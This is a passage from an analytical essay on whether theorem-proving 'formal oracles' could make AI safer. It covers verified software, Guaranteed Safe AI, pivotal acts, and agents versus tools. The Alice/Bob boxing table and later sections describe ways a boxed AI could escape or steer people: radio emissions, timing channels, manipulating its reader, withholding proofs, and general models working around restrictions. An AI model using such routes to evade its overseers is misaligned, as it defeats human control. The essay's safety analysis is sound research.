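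The December weaknesses are harder to handle, because millions of organisations have to act and no delay is likely to last until they have all finished. But most of them need only the instruction to switch and a reason to take it seriously. They can install a post-quantum cipher without knowing how the old one fails. Tsai quotes a report that, within hours of the NSA's warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets inactive since the currency's first year moved 50 coins from each to a newer and more secure type of address. They didn't need to see the attack to protect their coins, though they may have had other reasons for moving them.

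## Can the questions be chosen so that the answers make the world safer?

The owner of a formal oracle would largely decide which discoveries came first, and the order can matter a great deal. For example, a vaccine that exists before an engineered disease can protect people who would die if the vaccine arrived two years later.

Nick Bostrom turned this thought into a policy in 2002 and called it differential technological development. He defined it as slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). He emphasised timing because he thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed.

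The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists, philosophers in China's Warring States period who taught cities how to withstand sieges in the hope of making aggressive war impractical. Sandberg also points out that people didn't have to cross oceans before inventing vaccines. If vaccines had come first, the New World might have escaped its worst epidemics.

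Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research policy in *Differential technology development* (2022). They separate technologies that increase risk from those that reduce it, and divide the second group into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each. The last column of the table adds a question someone could ask a formal oracle.

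| Kind | What it does | Sandberg's example | Possible question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons | Prove that this reactor controller always shuts down above 600°C |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm from outside | Seat belts and airbags | Find the cheapest filter layout that removes 90% of particles in this simulated building |
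| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Replacements for chemicals that destroy ozone | Find a refrigerant that this simulator scores as efficient and harmless to ozone |

*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024) renamed the principle but kept its two requirements. Somebody must be able to foresee what a technology will do, and somebody must be able to change when it arrives. Both versions conclude that these requirements can sometimes be met.

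Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, added a political condition. He calls his version d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and *d/acc* (2025) argues that all the parts are needed. If people speed up technology without favouring defence, they constantly risk catastrophe or a strongman who takes over by offering protection. If they favour defence but hand control to a central authority, that authority may become the danger. If they try to stop progress altogether, anyone who cheats will get ahead.

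Buterin's main example is an imagined pandemic in 2042 that is ended by clean indoor air, pocket virus detectors and voluntary masks. Suppose each patient would normally infect three other people. Air filters that halve transmission reduce this to 1.5, so the disease still spreads. If masks halve it again, to 0.75, the outbreak dies out. Buterin looks for defences like these, which work without anyone having to identify an attacker or trust a government.

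Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI itself. It recommends speeding up AI tools for forecasting, for negotiating and verifying agreements, and for countering particular dangers such as pandemics and unsafe AI. The market will build many of these tools eventually, so the effort may bring them forward by only a few months. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months can reverse the order of two inventions. If a dangerous capability is 24 months away and its remedy is 27, bringing the remedy forward by four months means it arrives a month before the danger.

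One of Forethought's methods is to write better tests of performance on protective tasks, because developers improve whatever they can measure. With a formal oracle, writing the test would be almost all of the work. For example, someone who wrote a good program for scoring air filter designs would get a good design from the oracle.

### Why choosing well is difficult

Well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen's examples include Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival has a shield that stops 90% of them. If the country strikes first, 100 get through, so the shield is not much protection. But if the rival strikes first and destroys all but 50 of the missiles, only five of those get through. The shield is therefore most useful if its owner attacks first, which is why many analysts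 thought Reagan's shield would make nuclear war more likely.

Vaccines look safer, but an army could vaccinate its own soldiers and then spread the disease. Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the arrival of defences against them. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and notes that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped develop the weapons more than the defences.

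It seems possible to separate some helpful techniques from dangerous ones, though the mathematician John von Neumann thought it never would be. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, he wrote that the two are neighbours everywhere, so nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen counts fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft as clear cases where they can be separated, and it is hard to see how a fireproof wall could be used in an attack.

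Experts can miss a danger even when they are looking for it. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it to build stealth bombers. According to Sandberg, a technology's effects are easier to predict when the danger comes from its defining feature, as with a nuclear bomb, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. A powerful oracle would give people much less chance to watch, because it could produce the tenth generation of a design before anyone had used the first.

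The other great difficulty is that an owner controls only their own questions. Suppose ten well-meaning groups each have an oracle, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that some harmful project is a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse and notes that the same effect helps protective projects. If each group has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good defence, the chance that all ten reject it is about one in ten million. Forethought similarly observes that people can usually speed up a useful tool on their own but may need broad agreement to delay a harmful one.

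So the positive half of Bostrom's policy is much easier to carry out than the negative half. Critics of Buterin's earlier writing raised this problem, and he found it their most compelling criticism. They told him that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build all the good things, and somebody also has to slow down the bad ones.

A protective question is most useful if its answer helps defenders far more than attackers and still helps when other people ask worse questions. Three kinds come up repeatedly in discussions of AI: questions that ask for proofs about software, guarantees about AI systems, and theorems about alignment.

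### Programs that come with proofs

In 2014, engineers discovered a flaw called Heartbleed in software that protected a large share of the world's websites. A visitor could send the server a short message, state its length, and ask for the message back. The server did not check the stated length, so somebody who sent "hello" and claimed that it had 60,000 characters would get back "hello" followed by 59,995 characters from the server's memory, which might include other people's passwords.

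A programmer can rule out this kind of flaw with a proof. It takes three things:

- A specification. For every message m and every stated length k, the reply is the first k characters of m if m has at least k characters, and is empty otherwise.
- A program. If k is greater than the length of m, reply with nothing. Otherwise, copy characters from m one at a time until the reply has k of them.
- A proof that the program meets the specification for every possible m and k.

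The interesting part of the proof shows that after i steps of copying, the reply consists of the first i characters of m. This is true at the start, when i is 0 and the reply is empty. If it is true after i steps and i is less than k, copying the next character of m makes it true after i + 1 steps. That character exists because the program has already checked that m is at least k characters long. The copying stops when i equals k, so the reply is the first k characters of m, exactly as the specification requires.

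A tester who sent only messages whose stated length was correct would never have noticed Heartbleed, and nobody could test every possible message. The proof covers every message, but it guarantees only what the specification requires. If the specification had required only that the program never read beyond the end of a message, a program that always sent an empty reply would have passed.

The best-known demonstration that this can work for serious software is seL4, an operating system kernel (the innermost part of the system). According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), seL4's developers proved that the entire C program does what its formal specification requires, which also means that it never crashes or does anything the C language leaves undefined. Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces rules about which programs may read or change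 which data.

According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and its designers kept it small by leaving complex parts of the system outside it, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs also don't cover how long operations take. In 2018, researchers showed that many processors leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, and a proof about what a program computes cannot rule out such leaks.

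The main obstacle has been the amount of labor required. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or 435 lines of C per person per year. At that rate, verifying 30 million lines, roughly the size of the Linux kernel, would take nearly 70,000 person-years. A formal oracle would remove almost all the labor of proving, but people would still have to specify what the code is supposed to do.

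AI systems have already reduced the work needed to write small programs and prove that they meet their specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs and prove that they met them. It used three verification tools: Dafny, Verus (for the programming language Rust) and Lean. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reports results on AlgoVeri, a set of 77 tasks with matching specifications in all three.

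| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bursuc and colleagues, several general models combined | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini-3-Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| AlgoVeri, Goedel-Code-Prover | – | – | 62% |

Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the reasoning, whereas Lean needs the proof spelled out. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives this as the reason for the gap between them. The gap has been shrinking as models get better at writing proofs, and the last row shows how much a specialised system can gain. Bursuc and colleagues found that success on older Dafny problems, where the model only has to add the proof to an existing program, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Newer models have since overtaken the ones that produced all these figures.

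*AxDafny* (2026) shows what happens when a specification leaves something out. The system it describes wrote verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems from programming competitions, but only six of those programs passed the competitions' own tests. Forty-four took too long and two used too much memory, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications required correct answers and didn't mention speed. This formalisation gap is easy to notice when the programs run. Missing security requirements are more dangerous, since the program appears to work well until somebody attacks it.

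Conventional tests have the opposite weakness. In experiments with the code-writing system *WybeCoder* (2026), the share of problems where a program passed its tests rose quickly towards 100%, while the share with a complete proof rose much more slowly. Some of the unproved programs may be correct, but without a proof people can't be sure.

Verified software comes closer than most technologies to helping only defenders, but the oracle's answers can still help attackers, depending on the question. If someone asks for a proof that an existing program has no flaws, and it has one, the oracle may return an input that triggers the flaw, which an attacker could use directly. Asking for a new program together with its proof reveals much less that an attacker could use. Criminals could also use verified software, for example to make ransomware without the mistakes that sometimes let victims recover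 their files. Even so, the world would be considerably safer if nobody could break into anything.

Verified software would also make the world safer from AI. Forethought argues that strong information security could stop people from stealing powerful models and make it harder for a rogue model to copy itself elsewhere. But these benefits depend on adoption, and most organisations keep old software for as long as it appears to work. Buterin suggests that if an AI takes over equipment during a catastrophe, the equipment's owners should be liable for the damage. Hospitals, laboratories and power companies would then have a strong reason to install verified software.

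### Guarantees for AI systems

A few months after Christiano described the box, the LessWrong user asr (2011) asked in *What would defuse unfriendly AI?* whether good theorem provers, or tools for proving that a program can't tamper with its monitor, would remove the danger from AI. Such a proof is possible for the software around an AI. Proving something about the AI's effects on the world is much harder, because a proof needs a mathematical description of whatever it is about.

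David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a way of doing this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give a probability instead of a certainty.

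Suppose an AI controls the valve on a tank that holds 1,000 litres. In the world model, up to 20 litres flow in each minute and an open valve lets out 30. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The designers add a rule that opens the valve whenever the tank contains more than 980 litres and otherwise leaves the valve to the AI. If the tank contains 980 litres or less, it can't contain more than 1,000 a minute later. If it contains more than 980, the valve is open and the level falls by at least 10 litres a minute. So the tank never overflows, whatever the AI does.

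This proof doesn't require understanding the AI, which could be a huge neural network with bad intentions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to use the same principle on a larger scale in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The plan was for a "gatekeeper" to check a powerful AI's proposals for running something like an electricity grid, and to let through only those with a proof of safety.

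Now suppose a storm sends in 60 litres a minute. The tank overflows even though the proof contains no mistake. This is Andrew Dickson's main criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and somebody has to show that the symbols match the world. Dickson argues that for the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, showing this would require a far more accurate model of human biology than anyone has, and measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could make. Even if a model of a machine is correct, the machine may later change, so people would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

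A better verifier can't remove the risk that the world model is wrong. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of disaster is one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The total risk could then still be as high as about 5%. Reducing the one in a million to one in a billion would make almost no difference, but halving the chance of a wrong model would halve that figure.

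But a model doesn't have to be exact. The tank proof needs only an upper limit on the inflow, and an engineer could choose a very cautious one. The approach therefore looks promising for machines that people designed to be predictable, such as valves, reactors and parts of a power grid. It looks much weaker where the harm depends on how living bodies or human minds respond. For example, nobody has a usable upper limit on what a government might do because of an AI's advice.

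A formal oracle would supply the part of Guaranteed Safe AI that Dickson's criticism affects least. It could find the proofs and search for flaws in a proposed model, for instance by checking past weather records for a sequence of events that would have broken the assumed limit. People would still have to decide what counts as harm.

### Which theorem should the oracle prove?

Proofs about the physical world are difficult, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the oracle would also help very little with the mathematics behind alignment. In his unfinished dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a character named Alice adds one restriction after another to an oracle until her friend Bob can't find a way for it to do harm. By then the machine proves only theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proof goes to a verifier that outputs a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys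 the verifier.

Bob agrees that this might be safe, but he calls it useless. He works in the same field as Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have hardly ever had an exact theorem in mind without knowing whether it was true. Alice's box would put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but it would advance their field by "maybe a week or a month", because most of the work there is in thinking of the theorems.

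If the month spent on proving was part of a decade of research, proving was less than 1% of the work. By Amdahl's law, even an instant prover could speed up the field by only about 1%.

*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016), one of the institute's best-known results, supports this. It is about how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market, where a ticket pays one dollar if its statement turns out to be true. The prices are good if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. With that definition, "a program can produce such prices" is an exact claim that a formal oracle could have proved. But researchers had spent years looking for a good definition, and they would not have learned from the oracle that this was the one to try.

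A reply to *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* makes the same complaint about more ambitious plans. Alignment researchers sometimes consider the goal of making as much diamond as possible, because it seems about as simple as a physical goal can be. The reply points out that people have been trying for years to specify even this goal formally, and that an AI able to do so would be more than a theorem prover.

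Alice then suggests that the oracle could propose theorems itself. Bob finds this alarming, because a machine that chooses the framework for future AI has many ways to influence what people build. It might include a trick in the decision theory that they wouldn't notice. Checking the proofs would not reveal it, since the theorems would all be true.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if an AI could achieve a pivotal act (one large enough to end the danger for a while) by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. But he added that he wouldn't know how to build such an AI without it killing everyone.

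Other researchers have found exact questions that matter to them. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, describes one about reversible circuits in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). A reversible circuit turns a string of bits into another string of the same length, from which the original can always be recovered.

About a million 30-bit strings end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled strings at random, each of these would have a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ended in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. A circuit with none would be an astonishing coincidence unless something about its structure explained it. The conjecture is that an explanation always exists. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that accepts a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no such case, and accepts no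 explanation at all for at least 99% of random circuits.

The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker is allowed to accept explanations for some circuits that lack the property. This makes the conjecture attractive for alignment, since neural networks are probably too messy for complete proofs about their behaviour. Developers would still like to know why a network has never done anything terrible in testing, and whether that reason will continue to apply after testing ends. A formal oracle could try to settle the conjecture. If it found a proof that included the checking program, researchers could try that program on real networks. A refutation would also be informative, and would show that P and NP differ.

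Sarma (2017) was similarly hopeful about mathematical oracles and saw them as a possible resource for designing superintelligent agents safely. Sarma regarded existing computer algebra systems as primitive oracles and expected them to become powerful by the time anyone built such agents.

Yudkowsky's estimate also assumes that researchers would go on working as they did before. With an oracle, they could test far more definitions than they could by hand. For example, to test one of the penalties for side effects discussed earlier, a researcher could ask for a grid world with at most 20 squares in which an agent that obeys the penalty still ends up controlling every switch. A program can check any grid the oracle returns. In an afternoon, such a search might find a failure like Armstrong's loophole, in which the system builds a helper to hold power on its behalf. Researchers would still have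 to think of new definitions themselves, but they would learn very quickly what was wrong with each one.

This would probably make the oracle worth much more than a month to the field. But it wouldn't show that a definition with no known failures was the right one, since failures might appear only in worlds too large to search or in ways nobody had thought to ask about.

### Alignment research with a score

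Much alignment research in 2026 consists of experiments on language models and involves few theorems. Forethought hoped that AI would take over a lot of this work early enough for safety to keep up with AI's growing abilities. In that case, the problem might become "just an issue of devoting enough compute to it". Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI is much closer to taking over some parts of the work than others.

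In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents at Anthropic ten faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers could already measure each fault, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

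That is impressive, though one would expect AI to do well here because the measurement works as a scoring program. The usual risk is that a method improves the score more than it improves the model. A model could learn to avoid the kinds of deception that the test detects but still deceive people in other ways. Methods that work on small models also might not work on one capable enough to recognise the test.

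*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement instead, by having models choose the better proposal for safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reported a rerun in which newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

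With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%, and would reach 60% about once in 25 attempts. So the original result is weak evidence of skill, and a model that scores slightly below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. But a model that matched the human estimate would get about 71 pairs right, and these models were clearly well short of that.

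The results may differ from those of TasteVal, where a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, because the two tests define success differently. TasteVal rewards experiments that lead to good results on a task, while TASTE rewards agreement with experts, who disagree with each other fairly often. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks on TASTE when it disagreed with them. The TASTE finding still fits Yudkowsky's objection quite well. AI has become very good at solving alignment problems once someone has made them measurable, but there is little sign yet that it can tell which problems are worth measuring.

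Researchers could build a better test by funding many proposals and recording which ones worked. Each batch would take months or years, so a model would have few results to learn from. The most important proposals are methods of controlling an AI more capable than its overseers, and a failed trial of one might cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

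## Would it stop others from building a dangerous AI?

Owning a safe oracle does not by itself stop other people from building an unsafe AI. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, asked LessWrong readers for suggestions. One reader wondered why the subject mattered so much, since somebody would eventually build a dangerous AI unless something stopped them, and one AI that doesn't destroy the world "doesn’t automatically save the world".

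One careful group may reduce the total risk only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one group has a very powerful AI this year, the number of such groups doubles every year, and each group has a 2% chance per year of causing an irrecoverable catastrophe. Over six years there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 chances for a catastrophe, each of 2%, which gives a total risk of 72%. If the first group switches to a perfectly safe oracle and nobody else does, this removes six of those chances and the total risk is still 68%.

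In an online chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky told a group of mostly anonymous researchers that even if the leading projects cooperated, somebody else would build a dangerous AI "3 months or 2 years later". He expected intelligence agencies to steal copies of the code from one another and less careful companies to catch up. On this view, the leading projects have to use that short period to stop everyone else from building one.

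### From answering questions to a single bit

Early in Yudkowsky's dialogue between Alice and Bob, Bob points out that an agent able to build its own nanotechnology could stop other AIs from becoming superintelligent, at least for a while. An oracle only answers questions, so people would have to stop the other AIs themselves. They could ask it how to build the nanotechnology, but then they would be running the dangerous system after all.

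Alice still thinks that an oracle must be much safer, and their argument goes through seven versions of it.

| Alice's restriction | Bob's reply |
| --- | --- |
| The AI sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | Its circuits also give off radio waves, which it might learn to use |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads its answers |
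| Nobody tells it about people | It can work out a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | It can send more information by choosing when to answer |
| It answers at a fixed time | A few bits can't tell people much of interest |
| People ask which of two policies is the better way out of the danger | It may choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI |
| It proves theorems chosen in advance, and people see only whether each proof passed | This might work, but it is useless |

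The sixth restriction fails because a small answer can have large consequences. If people ask which of two treaties to sign, the answer is one bit long, but it could determine which country builds the next AI. Alice hopes that an oracle with bad goals couldn't cooperate with an AI that doesn't exist yet, but Bob thinks it could.

Only the last version satisfies Bob, and Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. People have known the answer since November 2026, and the theorem itself has not changed who can build a dangerous AI. Alice replies that the box could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob sees this as one more contribution to a big pool of useful things, like those of plenty of other inventions.

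Bob underrates the box as a tool for engineers. One reader commented that it is equivalent to a good SAT solver, because the user can recover a solution by asking about one bit at a time. For example, a chip design might be 1,000 bits long and have to score at least 50. The user asks for a proof that some design starting with 0 scores that well. If the proof passes, the first bit is 0, and if it doesn't, the user tries 1. The user repeats this for each bit and has a complete design after at most 2,000 questions, without reading anything the oracle wrote.

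This also lets the oracle choose among valid answers again, because it can pretend not to find some of the proofs. The reader noticed too that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

Bob's main complaint remains, since a better chip doesn't stop anyone else's project and may well speed it up. In notes at the end of the dialogue, Yudkowsky advises people who propose a restricted AI to explain exactly how they would use it to save the world. He expects most plans to turn out either unsafe or not very useful once they fill in the details.

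### Pivotal acts

Bob wants a pivotal act, meaning one large enough to end the danger for a while. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a LessWrong post, quotes Arbital's stricter definition, under which the act must "make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is strict because people are tempted to stretch the term. By either definition, a better test for deception in language models would not count, however useful, because a company could ignore it and still cause a catastrophe.

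Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is an AI building self-replicating nanomachines and using them to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He uses the example to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take, but doesn't recommend it. He says the act he has in mind would be easier to do safely but just as unacceptable politically.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky (2022) claims that "There are no pivotal weak acts". In other words, no AI can be safe simply because it is weak and still be strong enough to stop the others. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

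1. Preventing every other group in the world from building a dangerous AI takes a great deal of power.
2. If people could do it with their present abilities, they could do it now, without waiting for AI.
3. So the AI must be able to do or invent something that people can't.
4. An AI that capable is dangerous unless its makers have successfully designed it to be safe.

The second step is the easiest to dispute. Governments probably could close the world's largest data centres, but they haven't agreed to, partly because each would have to trust its rivals to do the same. A formal oracle might help, for instance by designing a method, with a security proof, for inspectors to check what a data centre has been computing without learning its owner's secrets. Yudkowsky would probably answer that the obstacle is larger than inspection. In the 2021 chat, he said that a world that agreed to shut down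 progress in its computing industry belonged in fiction.

The fourth step doesn't quite fit a formal oracle, which is narrow rather than weak. Yudkowsky allowed for this in a discussion with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, also in September 2021. They considered a fable in which aliens promise a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Yudkowsky thought people would then have a plausible way to survive. They could try to build a "shallow mind" that memorised an enormous number of patterns from proofs and searched very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would bring that sort of reward.

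Ngo went further and suggested that an AI trained only to prove theorems could far surpass people without acquiring any goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems with the same mental abilities they use to chip handaxes and manipulate one another, so these abilities are harder to separate than they seem. He compared separating them to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

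The results of 2026 support each of them in part. AI has proved theorems far harder than the ones they were discussing without destroying the world, as Ngo would have expected. But the most famous proofs came from general models that can also write software and use websites, and that sometimes work around the restrictions people set. Companies found it easier to build one general system than one that only does mathematics. AlphaProof is much closer to the narrow machine Ngo had in mind, and it has also solved open problems, though less famous ones.

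### The trade-off in numbers

Bob's case for an agent comes down to multiplying two probabilities. One is the chance of building the system safely, and the other is the chance that a safe system would then end the danger. The figures here are invented:

| System | Built safely | Then ends the danger | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Oracle | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Making the oracle safer barely helps, because even a perfectly safe one would have only a 10% chance of ending the danger. An oracle that people can build safely 90% of the time would need a 44% chance of ending the danger to match the agent.

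But the sum leaves out what happens when each system fails, which was Alice's point about the chamber on the Moon. Suppose an unsafe agent always causes an irrecoverable catastrophe, while an unsafe oracle does so half the time and otherwise just doesn't work. If a system neither ends the danger nor causes a catastrophe, the world carries on as before and survives by other means with probability w. The chance of survival is then 0.40 + 0.10w with the agent and 0.09 + 0.86w with the oracle.

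| Chance of getting through anyway (w) | With the agent | With the oracle | With neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 41% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 52% | 50% |
| 80% | 48% | 78% | 80% |

So someone who thinks the world is almost certainly doomed should gamble on the agent, someone who thinks its chances are about even should prefer the oracle, and an optimist should build neither. The agent is the best choice when w is below 41%, the oracle when w is between 41% and 64%, and doing nothing when w is above 64%. Much of the disagreement about oracles may be a disagreement about w.

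Yudkowsky thinks that w is very low, but also that nobody is close to knowing how to build the agent safely. If the agent's chance of being safe were 5% instead of 50%, its total in the first table would be 4%, less than half the oracle's. His arguments against the oracle therefore give little reason to prefer the agent.

People could also build the oracle first and use it to prepare for the agent. If its answers raised the chance of building the agent safely from 50% to 70%, the plan would succeed 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 50% of the time. That beats both of the original options, provided that nobody else builds a dangerous AI in the meantime.

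### Many small acts, or one fast one

Some people reject the search for a single decisive act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that many acts by many people and institutions could together move humanity onto a safer path. This takes more coordination, but nobody has to take such extreme risks. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* thought that the term encourages people to plan heroic deeds, although people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes.

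Small contributions can add up. Ten measures that each remove 7% of the remaining risk would together cut it roughly in half, and a formal oracle could plausibly help with several of them. For example, it could verify the software that guards AI models against theft. That would close one of the routes Yudkowsky worried about, but it wouldn't prevent independent discovery.

In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky answers Critch by asking what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and whether a world government strong enough to force them would stay friendly to its own citizens. The commenter explains that "burn all GPUs" was an attempt to be frank about how frightening any real solution would be. A vague process sounds gentler, but nobody can tell whether it is until somebody describes it in detail.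 This challenge is fair, but it applies only to measures that have to bind everyone, and verified software doesn't have to.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* gives one of the few detailed plans for using a theorem prover to carry out a pivotal act. The prover's owners would first use it to make at least $100 billion in finance, materials, nuclear energy or any other field where answers to exact questions are worth money. They would spend this on an intelligence agency to find dangerous AI research, then win support for an international ban on such research and help enforce it. The post puts the annual budget of the US National Security Agency at $10 billion, so $100 billion would pay for an agency of that size for ten years. The new agency could also use the prover to break widely used ciphers and find unknown flaws in software.

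The plan's inventor had called an earlier version "a stupid plan" in order to invite improvements. A commenter objected that getting rich and using the money to save the world are separate plans. The spending doesn't depend on the AI, since a very rich person could pay for the agency today. The plan mostly lacks authority. Governments would be unlikely to welcome a private agency that could read their messages, and the events of December 2026 suggest that they would step in early. Another commenter warned that many people would try to steal such a valuable oracle. The reply was that the machine would sit in a shielded room with no internet connection, which might stop everyone except a state.

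Another hope is that the oracle could help the leaders do centuries of research before others catch up. Ngo proposed "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can" as a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than engineering nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. A formal oracle could avoid modelling psychology by proving only theorems, but that would leave most of the work to people. If alignment needed 30 years of ordinary research and the leaders had two, the oracle would have to do 28 years' worth, or 93% of the work. Proving theorems may be less than 1% of the work, as discussed under the objection about choosing theorems.

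One way around this would be to speed up the researchers. If an oracle helped engineers to scan the researchers' brains and run them as software a thousand times faster than normal, they could do two thousand years of work in two years. But building the scanners and testing them on living tissue could easily take longer than the two years. The researchers would also have to remain sane and trustworthy throughout those two thousand years.

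### Services, agents and guards

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that the world may never need a single superintelligent agent. People want many different services from AI, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a program. Separate systems could supply each of these, and some could help develop better ones. Together, they might do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any one system pursuing long-range goals of its own. A formal oracle would fit easily into such a collection.

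Drexler addresses the question of other people's AI indirectly. He argues that anyone who later built a powerful, self-modifying agent would do so in a world that already had similarly capable AI for inventing defences. Computers protected by verified software would be harder for the agent to seize, and its makers would gain less from it because they could already buy most of the services it could provide.

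The writer Gwern Branwen has made the best-known case that agents will outcompete tools anyway. The argument is partly economic. If a job takes 1,000 steps and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours, while an agent might finish the whole job in an hour. A company that insists on approval will lose customers to one that doesn't. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses which data to study, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will learn faster than one that waits for instructions. AlphaProof already does a little of this when it chooses which lines of proof to pursue.

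The economic part of the argument is weaker in fields like surgery and nuclear power, where the law or the danger of mistakes already makes approval necessary. But it applies strongly to AI research, where few rules slow anyone down and the reward for speed is greatest.

A more direct problem, which Bob raises early in the dialogue, is that somebody can ask an oracle for an agent. "Find the program that earns the highest average score on these 10,000 simulated jobs" is a formal question, and the best answer might well be an agent. A careful owner could refuse to ask it, but someone who stole the oracle wouldn't. Even an innocent user who wanted a program to run a simulated power grid could get one that planned ahead and looked for ways around its limits. Drexler's services have the same weakness, because any collection of systems that can design software can probably design an agent.

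Bengio's Scientist AI proposal includes a more defensive use for a system without goals. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block it if the estimate is above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each carries a one-in-a-million risk, the risk of at least one disaster is about 1% a day and 97% a year. Keeping the risk below 1% a year would require a limit of about three in a billion per action. This is a worst case, because most actions would be far safer than the limit, but it shows how accurate the estimates would need to be.

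A formal oracle can't do the same job unless someone writes a program that scores harm. It could check a proposed action against a mathematical model if the model is exact enough, as in the plans for Guaranteed Safe AI.

Either kind of guard protects the world only from agents whose owners install it. The groups most likely to cause a catastrophe are probably also the least willing to accept a guard that slows them down. Bengio seems to be relying on more than technology. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, describes an open letter in which Bengio asks workers at the leading AI companies to consider leaving. Scott connects the letter with efforts to buy time for regulation and for AI that is safe by design.

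### Laws that favour tools

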